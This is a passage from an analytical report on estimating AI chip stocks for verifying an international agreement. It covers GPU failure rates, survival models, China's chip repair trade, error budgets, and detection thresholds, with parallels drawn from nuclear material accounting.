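Only permanent failure reduces the stock. A retired chip still counts unless its owner destroys it or sends it abroad.

*Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that Meta tracks separate rates for training failures, unplanned downtime and hardware swaps. The swap rate is the closest of the three to a measure of permanent loss, although technicians may repair a chip they have removed and return it to service.

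### Replacements on the Delta system

In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025), Cui, Ranjan and colleagues studied Delta, a research computer at the University of Illinois. They counted serious errors in its logs, treating identical messages within five seconds of each other as one error, and reported how many chips the operators replaced. The last two rows below are calculated from their counts.

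| | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 448 | 608 |
| Days observed | 895 | 146 |
| Serious errors | 14,821 | 1,821 |
| Chips replaced | 4 | 2 |
| Replacements per year | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 95% range | 0.1–0.9% | 0.1–3% |

The A100s had about 3,700 errors for every chip replaced. Most were memory-access errors, which a mistake in a user's program can also cause. Several thousand others came from a small helper processor on the chip, and a reset or reboot cleared them.

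A chip can often repair even damaged memory by switching to a spare row at its next reset. In one case the machine was out of service for 19 hours, but the chip did not need replacing. The operators replaced two H100s after this kind of repair failed, and four A100s because they wouldn't start.

These rates may be too low for commercial fleets. Delta's chips were busy only 40–50% of the time, and 146 days is too short to show how H100s wear out. Each H100 also had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often as each A100, probably because the H100 has more memory.

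### Newer fleets and older chips

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes 504 B200 chips that trained a language model called Solar Open in late 2025. The operators recorded 17 failures in 55 days. Ten produced an Nvidia error code, and the prescribed response to all ten was a restart, reset or reboot. Of the other seven, two were unreachable machines and five were problems such as slow performance. These records don't support counting each failure as a destroyed chip, which would imply an annual loss of 22%.

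A few bad machines can also account for many of the recorded incidents. Three of the cluster's 63 machines accounted for more than half of the times operators left a machine out of a job. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) describes a machine on another system that lost contact with a GPU three times in ten months. An analyst who treated each incident as a dead chip could subtract the same chip three times.

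The share of failures that need no repair varies widely. *Leto* (2026) cites 22.7% for 19 large training jobs at ByteDance and 73% for a study of 256 GPUs. After these failures, operators restarted the job on the same hardware.

Many of the remaining chips also return to service. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a fleet of thousands of GPUs whose operators try a software reboot or a power cycle, or send the machine to its vendor, depending on the fault. A repaired machine must pass a test of at least two hours before it rejoins the fleet. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's hardware failure rate of 2–5% a month and notes that many cases needed vendor repair. If all those failures had been permanent, IBM would have lost between a fifth and nearly half of its hardware every year.

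Older chips probably do fail more often. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports on a year of running 128 second-hand V100s, an Nvidia chip two generations older than the H100. The chips had eight hardware failures (6.25%) and 50 incidents that mostly needed only a restart or reboot. With so few hardware failures, the underlying rate could be from 3% to 12%.

For chips in their first two or three years, a permanent loss of about 1% a year fits the Delta data best, and 2% allows for heavier use. No one has published comparable replacement counts for H100s that have been in heavy use for five years.

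### Meta's training log and the 9% figure

The best-known failure rate comes from Meta's log of training its Llama 3 model, published in 2024. Lablup cites 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 H100s. To get an annual rate, an analyst scales the number of events to a full year and divides by the number of chips:

419 × (365 ÷ 54) ÷ 16,384 = 17%

People usually quote about 9%. Working backward, that corresponds to about 218 interruptions, just over half of the total:

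218 × (365 ÷ 54) ÷ 16,384 = 9%

The calculation presumably includes only the interruptions that Meta blamed on the GPUs and their memory. SpaceDaily repeated the result and described it as an annual failure rate that Meta had found.

The 9% annual rate is calculated correctly, but it counts interruptions to training rather than chips beyond repair. One chip could have caused several interruptions, and a reset could have fixed many of the others. On Delta, the H100s had 24 uncorrectable memory errors, and the operators replaced two chips. If one in twelve of the 218 interruptions had also led to a replacement, the annual rate would have been 0.75%. This ratio is very uncertain, but it suggests that the rate of permanent loss could be far below 9%.

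### How long chips last

In 2025 and 2026, investors argued over how many years technology companies should take to write off the cost of their AI chips. SpaceDaily reports that critics including the investor Michael Burry considered two or three years realistic. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, warned that chips lose 85–90% of their market value within three to four years. A low resale price is a good reason to write off a chip quickly, but the chip can still compute, so it should stay in the count. Luria also said that chips run so hot that some burn out, and those should be subtracted.

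Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traces a common claim about how long chips physically last to a post by an anonymous investor. The post quoted an anonymous Google architect, who said heavily used chips would last three years at most. Goedecke suspects the quote came from a paid interview, in which the architect had a reason to sound confident.

Google has said it runs eight-year-old TPUs at full utilization, and in February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said the company had never retired an A100 server. Both companies benefit if investors believe chips last a long time. A server can also stay in service after technicians replace some of its chips. Still, these statements are hard to reconcile with a three-year limit.

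The longest detailed record comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that ran from 2012 to 2019. Of the 19,319 Titan GPUs that *SSH-Net* (2026) analyzes, 4,220 (22%) had at least one recorded failure in nearly seven years. That is about 3.5% a year if every chip ran for the whole period.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, bases its failure rate of 30% a year on the same machine, whose GPUs lasted an average of 2.8 years before failing. At that rate, nearly 90% would have failed within seven years. The average may leave out GPUs that survived and count only those that failed or that the operators removed.

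Titan's failure rate also depended on the batch and on cooling. *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (2025) reports many more failures in the older batch of GPUs than in the newer one. Cold air entered at the bottom of each cabinet, and the GPUs there lasted longest. Goedecke notes that over 95% of them survived three years. After six years, survival was above 90% in the coolest positions but a little over 60% in the warmest. A rate from one data center may therefore be badly wrong for another, and a rate from the first three years may be too low for the next three.

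Economic life is easier to measure. Epoch AI defines a chip's "frontier lifespan" as the time from its release to the last leading model known to have been trained on it. According to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), the average is about four years. After that, a chip can still run finished models or train smaller ones, so removing it from the stock at that age would subtract a working chip.

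### A survival model

An analyst can combine purchases and losses by treating each year's chips as a separate group:

Stock = sum over all years of (chips bought that year × share still working)

If a constant share *d* of the chips fails each year, the share still working after *t* years is (1 − *d*)ᵗ. For example, Epoch AI estimates that designers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, more than half of them in that year. Growth by a factor of 2.6 a year implies purchases of roughly 1.2 million through 2022, then 1.8 million, 4.7 million and 12.3 million. Suppose each group was bought, on average, in the middle of its year. With a 5% annual loss, the stock in millions of H100e is:

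12.3 × 0.95^0.5 + 4.7 × 0.95^1.5 + 1.8 × 0.95^2.5 + 1.2 × 0.95^3.5 = 18.9

The table repeats this for three loss rates and then supposes that all production stopped at the end of 2025.

| Annual loss | Working when production stops | After 5 more years | After 10 more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19.6 million | 17.7 million | 16.0 million |
| 5% | 18.9 million | 14.6 million | 11.3 million |
| 9% | 18.1 million | 11.3 million | 7.0 million |

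While production continues, the choice of failure rate makes little difference to the count. The average chip is only about a year old, so the stock has had about one year of failures. Estimates using the highest and lowest rates differ by 1.5 million H100e, or 7% of everything sold. For China's estimated 1.9 million H100e, the same 7% would be about 140,000, far less than the uncertainty about smuggling.

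New purchases also keep the losses small relative to the stock. If the stock grew from 20 million to 52 million in a year, a 5% loss would remove 1 million of the original chips while buyers added more than 30 million. Epoch AI estimates that a typical chip lasts three to six years. Even if every chip failed after exactly three years, a stock growing by a factor of 2.6 a year would be less than 6% smaller than total sales.

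Under a freeze, a three-year lifetime would leave no chips after three years. With constant loss rates, the difference between the chip counts at 2% and 9% grows to 6.4 million H100e after five years and 8.9 million after ten. A verifier who could ignore attrition before the freeze would need to know it quite precisely once the freeze began.

A constant failure rate may also be too simple for a production freeze, because all the chips would be getting older. Suppose chips lose 2% a year until age three and 14% a year after that, roughly the pattern in the warmest positions in the bottom section of Titan's cabinets. If all the chips were a year old when the freeze began, 61% would still work five years later. A constant rate of 9% a year would give almost the same result, but failure data from the chips' first three years would have suggested a rate of 2%.

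Owners retire old chips today because they can buy better ones. If they couldn't, a ten-year-old chip would be worth keeping and a broken one would be worth an expensive repair, so permanent losses could fall even as faults became more common.

### The repair trade in China

China already has a repair business of this kind, because Nvidia can't legally service the restricted chips there. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025) reports that about a dozen small companies fixed advanced Nvidia chips, including H100s and A100s. One repaired up to 500 a month and had a test room that could hold 256 servers. Another said it could repair up to 200.

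If all dozen companies matched the average of those two, they could repair about 50,000 chips a year. The true number is probably lower, because both figures are maximums and the other companies may be smaller. But an analyst who subtracted every chip that broke down in China could remove tens of thousands of chips that were later repaired and used again.

Industry sources told BNN Bloomberg that an Nvidia GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair. That is the time to a first serious fault, and a repaired chip can last longer. Of two repair companies, the larger charged $1,400 to $2,800 per chip, and the other charged about 10% of the original price. They fixed circuit boards and memory faults and replaced broken parts. Some replacement parts may come from other broken chips, so two failures could reduce the stock by only one chip.

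Outside China, Nvidia usually replaces a defective chip under a warranty that normally lasts three years. An analyst who subtracts the failed chip without adding its free replacement will underestimate the stock.

### False scrapping and certified destruction

Under an agreement, a government could report working chips as dead and keep them. For example, if a country started with 2 million H100e and lost 2% a year but reported losing 9%, its declared stock after five years would be 1.25 million, while 1.81 million would still work. The missing 560,000 H100e would look like ordinary attrition, especially if the inspectors believed the figure from Meta's log.

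*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that would treat broken, surplus and decommissioned chips as working until an international technical body certifies their destruction. Countries could not destroy chips without oversight, and could not salvage their parts unless the body allowed it.

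Under this rule, the verifier subtracts only chips covered by certificates, so it doesn't have to estimate a failure rate. The resulting total will include some chips that don't work, but overcounting is the safer mistake for a verifier worried about hidden capacity. The rule would need an exception for chips lost in a fire or at sea, and a government could abuse that exception.

Checking which chip is being destroyed is also difficult. A dead chip can't respond to a cryptographic challenge, and its label is weak evidence of its identity. Inspectors would have to examine the processor and memory directly, or record each chip's built-in identity while it still works and then keep the chip under seal until it is destroyed.

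Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price, so that nobody repairs them for use in an unmonitored facility. Governments would have to match what repairers would pay. If a working H100 is worth $25,000, each repair attempt costs $2,800 and half of attempts succeed, a broken one is worth about $9,700 to a repairer. A government that offered $2,000 would mostly receive chips that no one could fix. Scher and colleagues therefore also want authorities to monitor repair shops, whose records could reveal chips that their owners had reported as scrapped.

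## Balancing the account and sizing the error

Adding up legal imports, domestic production and smuggling gives about 2 million H100e inside China at the end of 2025. The true figure could plausibly be between 1.5 million and 3 million, mainly because there is so little public evidence on smuggling. With an error that large, a government could hide more than a third of its chips and still have an even chance of going unnoticed.

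### China's balance at the end of 2025

| Term | H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Smuggled arrivals | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| Total | 2.03 million | |

The first two rows come from ChinaTalk and the third from Epoch AI. The starting stock is negligible if the account starts in 2020, before Chinese companies had bought many of these chips. The table assumes no exports. Neither ChinaTalk nor the calculations below subtract failed chips. Permanent losses of 2% a year would remove only about 40,000 H100e.

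The total is slightly higher than the 1.9 million derived earlier from Epoch AI's figures, mostly because ChinaTalk includes nine smaller Chinese chipmakers.

A rough update to the end of 2026 would add 880,000 H100e from Huawei, about 115,000 licensed H200s and, if smuggling continued at its 2025 rate, another 480,000 H100e. The total would then be about 3.5 million, not counting any new chips from the smaller makers. The 2025 account is better for studying errors because the 2026 additions are partly forecasts.

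### The error budget

An error budget lists how much each term adds to the uncertainty of the total. To build one, an analyst first turns each 90% interval into a standard deviation, a measure of the typical error. In a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, 90% of values lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean, so the whole interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide:

- Legal imports: (570,000 − 395,000) ÷ 3.29 = 53,000
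- Domestic production: (1,100,000 − 560,000) ÷ 3.29 = 164,000

The same method doesn't suit smuggling. It would give a standard deviation of about 400,000 around an estimate of 660,000, and therefore a 5% chance that smugglers brought in fewer than zero chips. A lognormal distribution avoids this. It never falls below zero, and it has a long tail of high values, which fits a quantity that could be several times larger than the known cases suggest. The logarithm of the quantity follows a normal distribution, with standard deviation *s*:

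- s = ln(1,600,000 ÷ 290,000) ÷ 3.29 = 0.519
- Mean = 660,000 × e^(s²/2) = 755,000
- Standard deviation = 755,000 × √(e^(s²) − 1) = 420,000

The long tail pulls the mean above the median of 660,000.

If the three errors are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up:

| Term | Standard deviation (H100e) | Variance (billions) | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
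| Legal imports | 53,000 | 3 | 1% |
| Domestic production | 164,000 | 27 | 13% |
| Smuggling | 420,000 | 176 | 86% |
| Total | 454,000 | 206 | 100% |

The standard deviation of the total is the square root of the summed variances. Using the mean for smuggling instead of the median gives a total of 2.12 million H100e. The 90% interval, allowing for the long tail, is about 1.55 million to 2.95 million.

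Replacing Epoch AI's smuggling estimate with ChinaTalk's 452,000 H100e lowers the total in the first table to 1.8 million. Smuggling would still account for about 80% of the variance.

An analyst can use the budget to decide which evidence to look for next. Knowing legal imports exactly would reduce the standard deviation of the total only from 454,000 to 451,000. Exact figures for domestic production alone would reduce it to 423,000, and exact figures for smuggling alone would reduce it to 173,000. Nvidia's correspondence with suspicious customers could therefore be much more useful than its order book for the H20.

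### Errors that the terms share

Adding variances is correct only if the errors are unrelated. When two errors tend to go in the same direction, the variance of their sum is larger:

Variance of A + B = variance of A + variance of B + 2 × r × (standard deviation of A) × (standard deviation of B)

Here *r* is the correlation, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for errors that always move together. If *r* were 0.5 between every pair of terms in China's account, the standard deviation of the total would rise from 454,000 to 553,000. If *r* were 1, it would be 637,000.

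The conversion to H100e may cause correlated errors. The H20 and Huawei's 910C both look better when judged by memory speed than by arithmetic speed. If arithmetic speed understates what these chips can do, the estimates of both legal imports and domestic production are too low. In an extreme example of how much the choice of unit can matter, IFP expected the United States to gain either 21 or 49 times as much computing power as China from chips made in 2026, assuming no exports or smuggling. The two figures differ only in whether Blackwell chips get credit for their 8-bit or their faster 4-bit speed, so more accurate chip counts wouldn't settle which figure to use.

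Estimates can also agree because they share a source. ChinaTalk took its figures for legal imports and for Huawei from Epoch AI, so the two organizations' agreement on those figures is not independent confirmation.

The safeguards glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) distinguishes random errors, which inspectors can reduce by repeating a measurement, from systematic errors, which they can't. The three published smuggling estimates share systematic errors because they draw on many of the same newspaper reports and use similar models. If each estimate had an error of 420,000 H100e and the errors were independent, the error of their average would be 242,000. With a correlation of 0.8, which is a guess, it would be 391,000, so the second and third estimates would reduce the error very little.

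Some errors cancel out. If an analyst records a legally sold H20 as smuggled, the count of legal sales falls and the count of smuggled chips rises by the same amount, so the total doesn't change.

The budget also leaves out mistakes, such as transcription errors, which the IAEA excludes from its error estimates as well. Mistakes can be large. Epoch AI, for example, double-counted Oracle's chips, which added 5% to its world total. The published intervals may also be too narrow. Amazon, for instance, disclosed a number of Trainium2 chips well below Epoch AI's plausible range. The standard deviation of 454,000 for China's total is therefore probably too low. If the 90% intervals in China's account contained the truth only 70% of the time, it should be about 1.6 times as large, or 720,000.

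### The unaccounted quantity and its test

If inspectors could count the chips in China's data centers and warehouses, they would subtract that count from the stock in the account to find the unaccounted quantity. Nuclear inspectors make the same subtraction. The IAEA calls the result "material unaccounted for" and calculates it as the beginning inventory, plus increases, minus decreases, minus the ending inventory. A positive result means material seems to be missing, and a negative one means there seems to be too much.

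Errors in the records can produce a gap even if no one has hidden chips, so inspectors choose an alarm level in advance. If they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, the level is 1.645 standard deviations, which for China would be about 750,000 H100e.

But a government that hid exactly 750,000 H100e would set off the alarm only half the time, because the error in the account is as likely to shrink the apparent gap as to enlarge it. For a 95% chance of an alarm, the hidden quantity has to be 1.645 standard deviations larger, or 3.29 in total. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, describes a formula that the IAEA has since abandoned, which used the same multiplier to calculate the smallest loss inspectors could expect to detect.

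The smallest gap an analyst can reliably detect is 3.29 standard deviations, which is also the full width of the 90% interval. The gap must therefore be at least twice the plus-or-minus error on the stock. With today's public estimates, that is about 1.5 million H100e, nearly three-quarters of China's estimated stock. If the error were plus or minus 5% on a stock of 2 million H100e, the gap would have to be at least 200,000 H100e, or 10% of the stock.

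| Hidden chips (H100e) | Chance of an alarm, public estimates | Chance of an alarm, error of ±5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 8% | 50% |
| 200,000 | 11% | 95% |
| 500,000 | 29% | almost 100% |
| 750,000 | 50% | almost 100% |
| 1 million | 71% | almost 100% |
| 1.5 million | 95% | almost 100% |

The table assumes that the inspectors count what they find without error. Any mistakes of their own would lower the chances.

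The acceptable rate of false alarms is a political choice. According to the IAEA's glossary, the rate is usually set low, for example at 1%. At that rate, the smallest gap that inspectors could reliably detect would rise to 1.8 million H100e for the public estimates and 240,000 for an error of 5%. Lyman argues for accepting more false alarms to catch more diversions. At a false alarm rate of 20%, inspectors using the public estimates could reliably detect a gap of 1.1 million H100e. That rate might be tolerable if an alarm led only to another visit, but not if it led to a public accusation or the end of an agreement.

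No one has inspected China's stock, so the closest thing to a count is the official total for the end of 2025, about 1.6 million H100e. Subtracting this from the mean estimate of 2.12 million leaves 520,000 H100e unaccounted for, which is below the alarm level, so the official total passes the test. It passes by a smaller margin if the test allows for the lopsided distribution of smuggling, because any total below about 1.55 million would then trigger the alarm. The official total could leave out most of the smuggled chips and still pass.

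Much of this statistical work would be unnecessary if China supplied a full list of its chips. When nuclear inspectors count separate items, such as fuel assemblies, the IAEA expects the unaccounted quantity to be zero and investigates any other result. Chips are also separate items, so with a complete list of serial numbers, inspectors could ask about each missing chip, however small the total gap. They need standard deviations when part of the account is an estimate, as the number of smuggled chips will be unless China declares them.

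### ChinaTalk's total

ChinaTalk gives a higher total of 2.8 million H100e (90% range 1.8 to 4.8 million) because it includes about 1.03 million H100e that Chinese companies can use remotely. Without these, its total would be 1.8 million.

ChinaTalk's range is probably too wide. The lower limits of its four terms add up to 1.75 million and the upper limits to 4.8 million, so ChinaTalk probably calculated the range by adding them. That would be right if the four estimates were always too high or too low together. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is about 537,000 and the 90% interval is roughly 2.25 to 4 million, with remote access accounting for 48% of the variance and smuggling for 42%. Some of the errors are related, so the real interval is probably wider than this but narrower than ChinaTalk's.

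The uncertainty about remote access could also be much larger than ChinaTalk allows. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the rented capacity between 670,000 and 9 million H100e, with the lower end more likely if existing reports are accurate. At the upper end, China would have about five times as much capacity abroad as at home.

### The demand-side check

ChinaTalk's separate estimate of China's demand for computing, by the analyst Nick Corvino, has four steps:

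- Running AI models for users would keep 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. Business customers account for the largest share, about 50,000, on the assumption that China's business demand is 40% of America's. Corvino is least confident about the 45,000 for surveillance, military and industrial systems.
- These chips aren't always busy, because demand falls at night and operators keep spare capacity for peaks. Dividing by an assumed utilization of 55% gives 431,000 H100e.
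- Training takes 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80% utilization, each chip supplies 2,336 hours, so China needs about 128,000 H100e for training.
- Together, these make a minimum of about 558,000 H100e. Dividing by 20%, the assumed share of all China's chips in use at a given moment, gives 2.8 million.

The result depends mostly on the last step. Based on conversations and other people's estimates, Corvino considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible. The total is 5.6 million H100e at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%. Near 20%, each percentage point changes the total by about 140,000 H100e.

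The last step also seems to allow for idle time twice. The 558,000 H100e already include chips that stand idle at night or between training runs. Capacity in use averages only about 271,000 H100e (237,000 for users and 34,000 for training). If that is 20% of all China's chips, the total is 1.4 million, half the published figure. The 20% could instead mean the share of chips in service at all, but then four out of five would be in transit, in storage or otherwise unused, which is hard to believe when Chinese buyers pay smugglers a premium for more.

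The two estimates may not measure the same thing, because Corvino applies the 20% to every chip China has ever bought, while the supply total includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The demand estimate is a million H100e higher than the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counts inside China.

The workload figures are uncertain too. A ChinaTalk reader cited an official statement that China processes 140 trillion tokens a day, and calculated that this would take 7.3 million H100e, about 30 times the 237,000 in the estimate, before any allowance for idle chips. That figure follows if each H100e processes 0.8 million tokens an hour, the rate Corvino used for American business customers. Much of the gap could disappear if the official count includes users' prompts and the output of small models, which take far less computing per token, but nobody has reconciled the two figures.

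The close match between the two totals is mostly luck. Even if both methods were sound and their only errors were the ones in their stated ranges, the totals would fall within 100,000 H100e of each other only about 7% of the time. Combining the two estimates would then lower the standard deviation modestly, from 537,000 to about 473,000. The problems with the demand estimate justify a smaller reduction, or none.

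ChinaTalk is confident that its supply total is correct within an order of magnitude, but would be shocked if it were much more accurate than that. It later wrote in *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* that the two estimates agreed on roughly 2.5 to 2.8 million, and warned that a single total gives only partial information.

### Could intelligence agencies get within 5%?

Governments have better evidence than newsletters. On an optimistic view, American and Chinese intelligence agencies could probably estimate each other's AI chip stocks to within 5%. Companies keep ordinary business records, and few people will have a reason to falsify them until an agreement is close. A government that wanted a deal could also help prove its own total.

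Skeptics reply that the public estimates of Huawei's 2025 output in IFP's comparison differ by 50%, and they doubt that intelligence agencies will do much better in the next few years. Each government might also distrust records produced by the other's companies. Experts don't even agree on what the public estimates are. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025 as double the highest public estimate, but SemiAnalysis estimated 805,000.

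The disagreement about Huawei would be enough to push the error past the 5% target. Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2025 output at 530,000 H100e, close to SemiAnalysis's figure. An estimate a third lower would reduce China's total by about 177,000 H100e, or nearly 9%.

If plus or minus 5% is a 90% interval, the total can have a standard deviation of at most about 61,000 H100e. Legal imports alone contribute 53,000. Because the errors add in quadrature, that leaves about 30,000 for domestic production and smuggling together. Their combined standard deviation is now 451,000, so the agencies would have to reduce it by a factor of 15.

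The argument from ordinary records is strongest for legal imports, because the US government could obtain Nvidia's orders. It is reasonable for domestic production, since SMIC and Huawei need internal records, although a foreign agency would have to obtain them. It is weakest for smuggling, because smugglers already falsify records. American agencies probably know of cases that the public doesn't, but China's Ministry of State Security has reportedly helped keep some of the trade going. If secret evidence reduced the smuggling error by three-quarters and the domestic error by half, the total would still be uncertain by about 12% in either direction, so an error of 5% looks unachievable without China's help.

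China would have an easier time estimating the American stock, because US companies disclose much more. But that stock was roughly 14 million H100e at the end of 2025, so a 5% error would be about 700,000 H100e, more than a third of China's entire stock. If both countries' estimates had the same percentage error, China would be much more uncertain than the United States about how many chips the other might be hiding.

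Whether 5% is accurate enough depends on the agreement. Suppose that each country has to destroy a share *f* of its chips, and one of them keeps a share *h* hidden. It ends up with more than the intended stock by a fraction of:

h × f ÷ (1 − f)

If a country hid 5% of its chips and destroyed half of its declared stock, it would keep 5% more than intended. For example, a country with 2 million H100e would keep 1.05 million instead of 1 million. If the agreement required destroying 90%, the country would keep 290,000 instead of 200,000, or 45% too many. At 99%, it would keep 119,000 instead of 20,000, almost six times the limit.

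## How well the same method worked for plutonium and uranium

Governments have kept accounts of nuclear weapons material, similar to the chip balance, since the 1940s. In 2009, the United States could not account for about 2% of its plutonium, even with full access to its own records. Russia and China don't publish their military stocks, and outsiders' estimates of those stocks come with stated errors of 9% to 21%. Some of those estimates later changed by more than the stated error.

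A nuclear weapon needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium (HEU). Plutonium forms in reactors when uranium absorbs neutrons. HEU comes from enrichment plants, which raise the share of the isotope uranium-235 from 0.7% to about 90% for weapons. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), an independent group of experts, estimates in *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) that the world had about 1,240 metric tons of HEU and 570 tons of separated plutonium at the start of 2025. About 173 tons of this total, less than a tenth, were under international safeguards or monitoring.

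### Measuring a reactor's past output

A government could falsify the operating records it uses to support a declaration of past production. Fetter (1993), in *Nuclear Archaeology*, therefore proposed checking declarations against physical evidence in the plants.

Many plutonium reactors hold their uranium fuel in channels through a large block of graphite, which slows the neutrons. The fuel yields about one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, so a 100-megawatt reactor running for 300 days makes about 30 kg. Operators remove the fuel, but the graphite usually stays for the life of the reactor. Inspectors can use it to estimate total output:

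1. They take graphite samples from many points in the reactor.
2. In each sample they measure the isotopes of an impurity such as titanium. Neutrons turn some isotopes into others, so the ratio between them shifts as the reactor runs.
3. From the shift they calculate how many neutrons passed through that point over the reactor's life.
4. A computer model of the reactor converts the neutron counts into plutonium and adds up the total.

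Fetter expected an accuracy of about 10%. An American team later tested the method on Trawsfynydd Unit II, a power reactor in Wales. *Establishing Confident Accounting for Russian Weapons Plutonium* (Wood, Reid and colleagues, 2002) reports that 90 samples gave an estimate of 3.63 tons, with a standard error of 5.2%. The estimate was within 0.3% of the operator's figure, which the team did not know, according to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Trawsfynydd Plutonium Estimate*. This was partly luck, since an estimate with a standard error of 5.2% would come that close only about one time in twenty.

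Errors in the estimates for separate reactors partly cancel. Wood and colleagues calculate that if the estimate for each of Russia's 13 plutonium reactors had an independent error of 5%, the error in the total would be 1.4% (5 ÷ √13). They concede that the errors wouldn't be fully independent. With a correlation of 0.5 and equal output from each reactor, the error would be 3.7%. Uncertainty about how much plutonium the operators lost when they separated it from the fuel adds another 1–2%.

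The method has limits because operators can also use a reactor's neutrons to make tritium, another weapons material, and the graphite doesn't show which product they made. Some reactors also have too little permanent material to sample, and owners may have dismantled others. *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security*, a review of past stock checks, notes that no government's published account mentions using such methods.

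The method is harder to apply to uranium. Enrichment plants leave behind tails, which are uranium with most of the uranium-235 removed. A thousand kilograms of tails could come from making 5.5 kg of weapons uranium or 220 kg of reactor fuel. Fetter suggested telling these apart by a rarer isotope, uranium-234. Its ratio to uranium-235 differs by 10–12% between the two cases, but the uranium-234 content of natural ore can also vary by more than 10%. Sharp finds in *Applications and Limitations of Nuclear Archaeology in Uranium Enrichment Plants* that inspectors may still be able to distinguish the two products without knowing the ore, but that estimating how much was made is harder.

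Researchers are still looking for better evidence of what enrichment plants have produced. *Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction* (2021) reports that radiation measurably damages PTFE, the plastic sold as Teflon. At the doses expected in enrichment equipment, this damage could show whether a plant had made weapons-grade uranium.

### The US plutonium account

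The most detailed national account is the US Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944–2009* (2012). It has the same form as the chip balance:

| Item | Tons |
|---|---|
| Produced or acquired | 111.7 |
| Removed (waste, weapons tests, decay and other uses) | −14.0 |
| Classified transactions and rounding | +0.1 |
| Stock the records imply | 97.8 |
| Stock on hand | 95.4 |
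| Unaccounted quantity | 2.4 |

The missing 2.4 tons would be enough for hundreds of weapons, but some or all of it may never have existed. Early production figures came from imprecise reactor calculations, and about two-thirds of the gap arose before the late 1960s.

Waste explains much of the rest. The original records showed that Rocky Flats, a weapons plant in Colorado, put 333 kg of plutonium into its waste between 1954 and 1970. A later study raised this to 1,101 kg, because the instruments of the time could not measure the contents of waste containers well. The department had not yet entered this correction in its balance. Doing so would reduce the national gap by a third. Workers had already reduced the gap from its 1994 level of 2.8 tons by recovering 400 kg while cleaning out Rocky Flats and Hanford, a production site in Washington State.

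The balance includes 7.8 tons discarded as waste, but the department's own site surveys found 9.7 tons. Using the higher figure would shrink the gap to about 0.5 tons. *Plutonium wastes from the US nuclear weapons complex*, from the Institute for Policy Studies, estimates 12.7 tons. If that were right, the country would have 2.5 tons more plutonium than it recorded producing. The size of the gap, and even whether it is a shortage, therefore depends on how much plutonium people threw away decades ago. A chip account has a similar weakness if nobody verifies which chips owners have scrapped.

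### Estimates for Russia and China

Outsiders have to estimate the other large military stocks. The plutonium figures below are IPFM estimates for the start of 2025, published in the yearbook of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The HEU figures are for the start of 2024 and come from *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*, by Friess, Kütt and colleagues. All four figures cover material in weapons or available for them.

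| Stock | Estimate (tons) | Stated error |
|---|---|---|
| Russian plutonium | 88 ± 8 | 9% |
| Russian HEU | 672 ± 120 | 18% |
| Chinese plutonium | 2.9 ± 0.6 | 21% |
| Chinese HEU | 14 ± 3 | 21% |

These ranges are narrower than the one for China's chips, which runs from 27% below the mean estimate to 39% above it. But when a stock is large, even a modest percentage of it can be a lot of material. The 120 tons of uncertainty about Russian HEU would be enough for about 5,000 weapons, by the conversion in the PTFE study.

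Estimates of China's fissile material stockpile use much the same reasoning as a count of chips from fab capacity. In *China's Fissile Material Production and Stockpile*, Zhang (2017) used published Chinese sources to work out when each plant ran and how its capacity grew. The Lanzhou enrichment plant, for example, could have made about 6.4 tons of highly enriched uranium by the time it stopped making weapons material around 1980. Zhang made the same calculation for the other plants, then subtracted the material China used in weapons tests and reactor fuel.

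New sources raised the estimate of China's plutonium stock by 61%. In *China's HEU and Plutonium Production and Stocks* (2011), Zhang had put it at 1.8 tons, plus or minus 0.5, so the 2017 estimate is well above the top of the earlier range. For France's HEU, two estimates have ranges that don't overlap, so at least one is wrong. The IPFM estimate is 25 tons, plus or minus 6, while Friess and colleagues cite another analysis that gives 6 to 10 tons, plus or minus 2.

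According to Wood and colleagues, the Russian analyst Anatoli Diakov presented two conference papers within weeks of each other, one putting Russia's total plutonium production at 125 tons and the other at 150. He later stood by the lower figure. Wood and colleagues thought that any honest estimate based on reactor histories would have an error of tens of tons. The current error of 8 tons is much smaller, but Russia has published no total to check it against.

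Government estimates aren't necessarily much better. In *The History of Plutonium Production in China* (2017), Zhang cites a US Department of Energy estimate, reported in 1999, that China had 1.7 to 2.8 tons of weapons plutonium. That range is 24% either side of the midpoint, even though the department presumably had access to American intelligence and China had stopped production years earlier. This weakens the case that intelligence agencies could estimate a rival's chips to within 5%.

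### Declarations that inspectors could check

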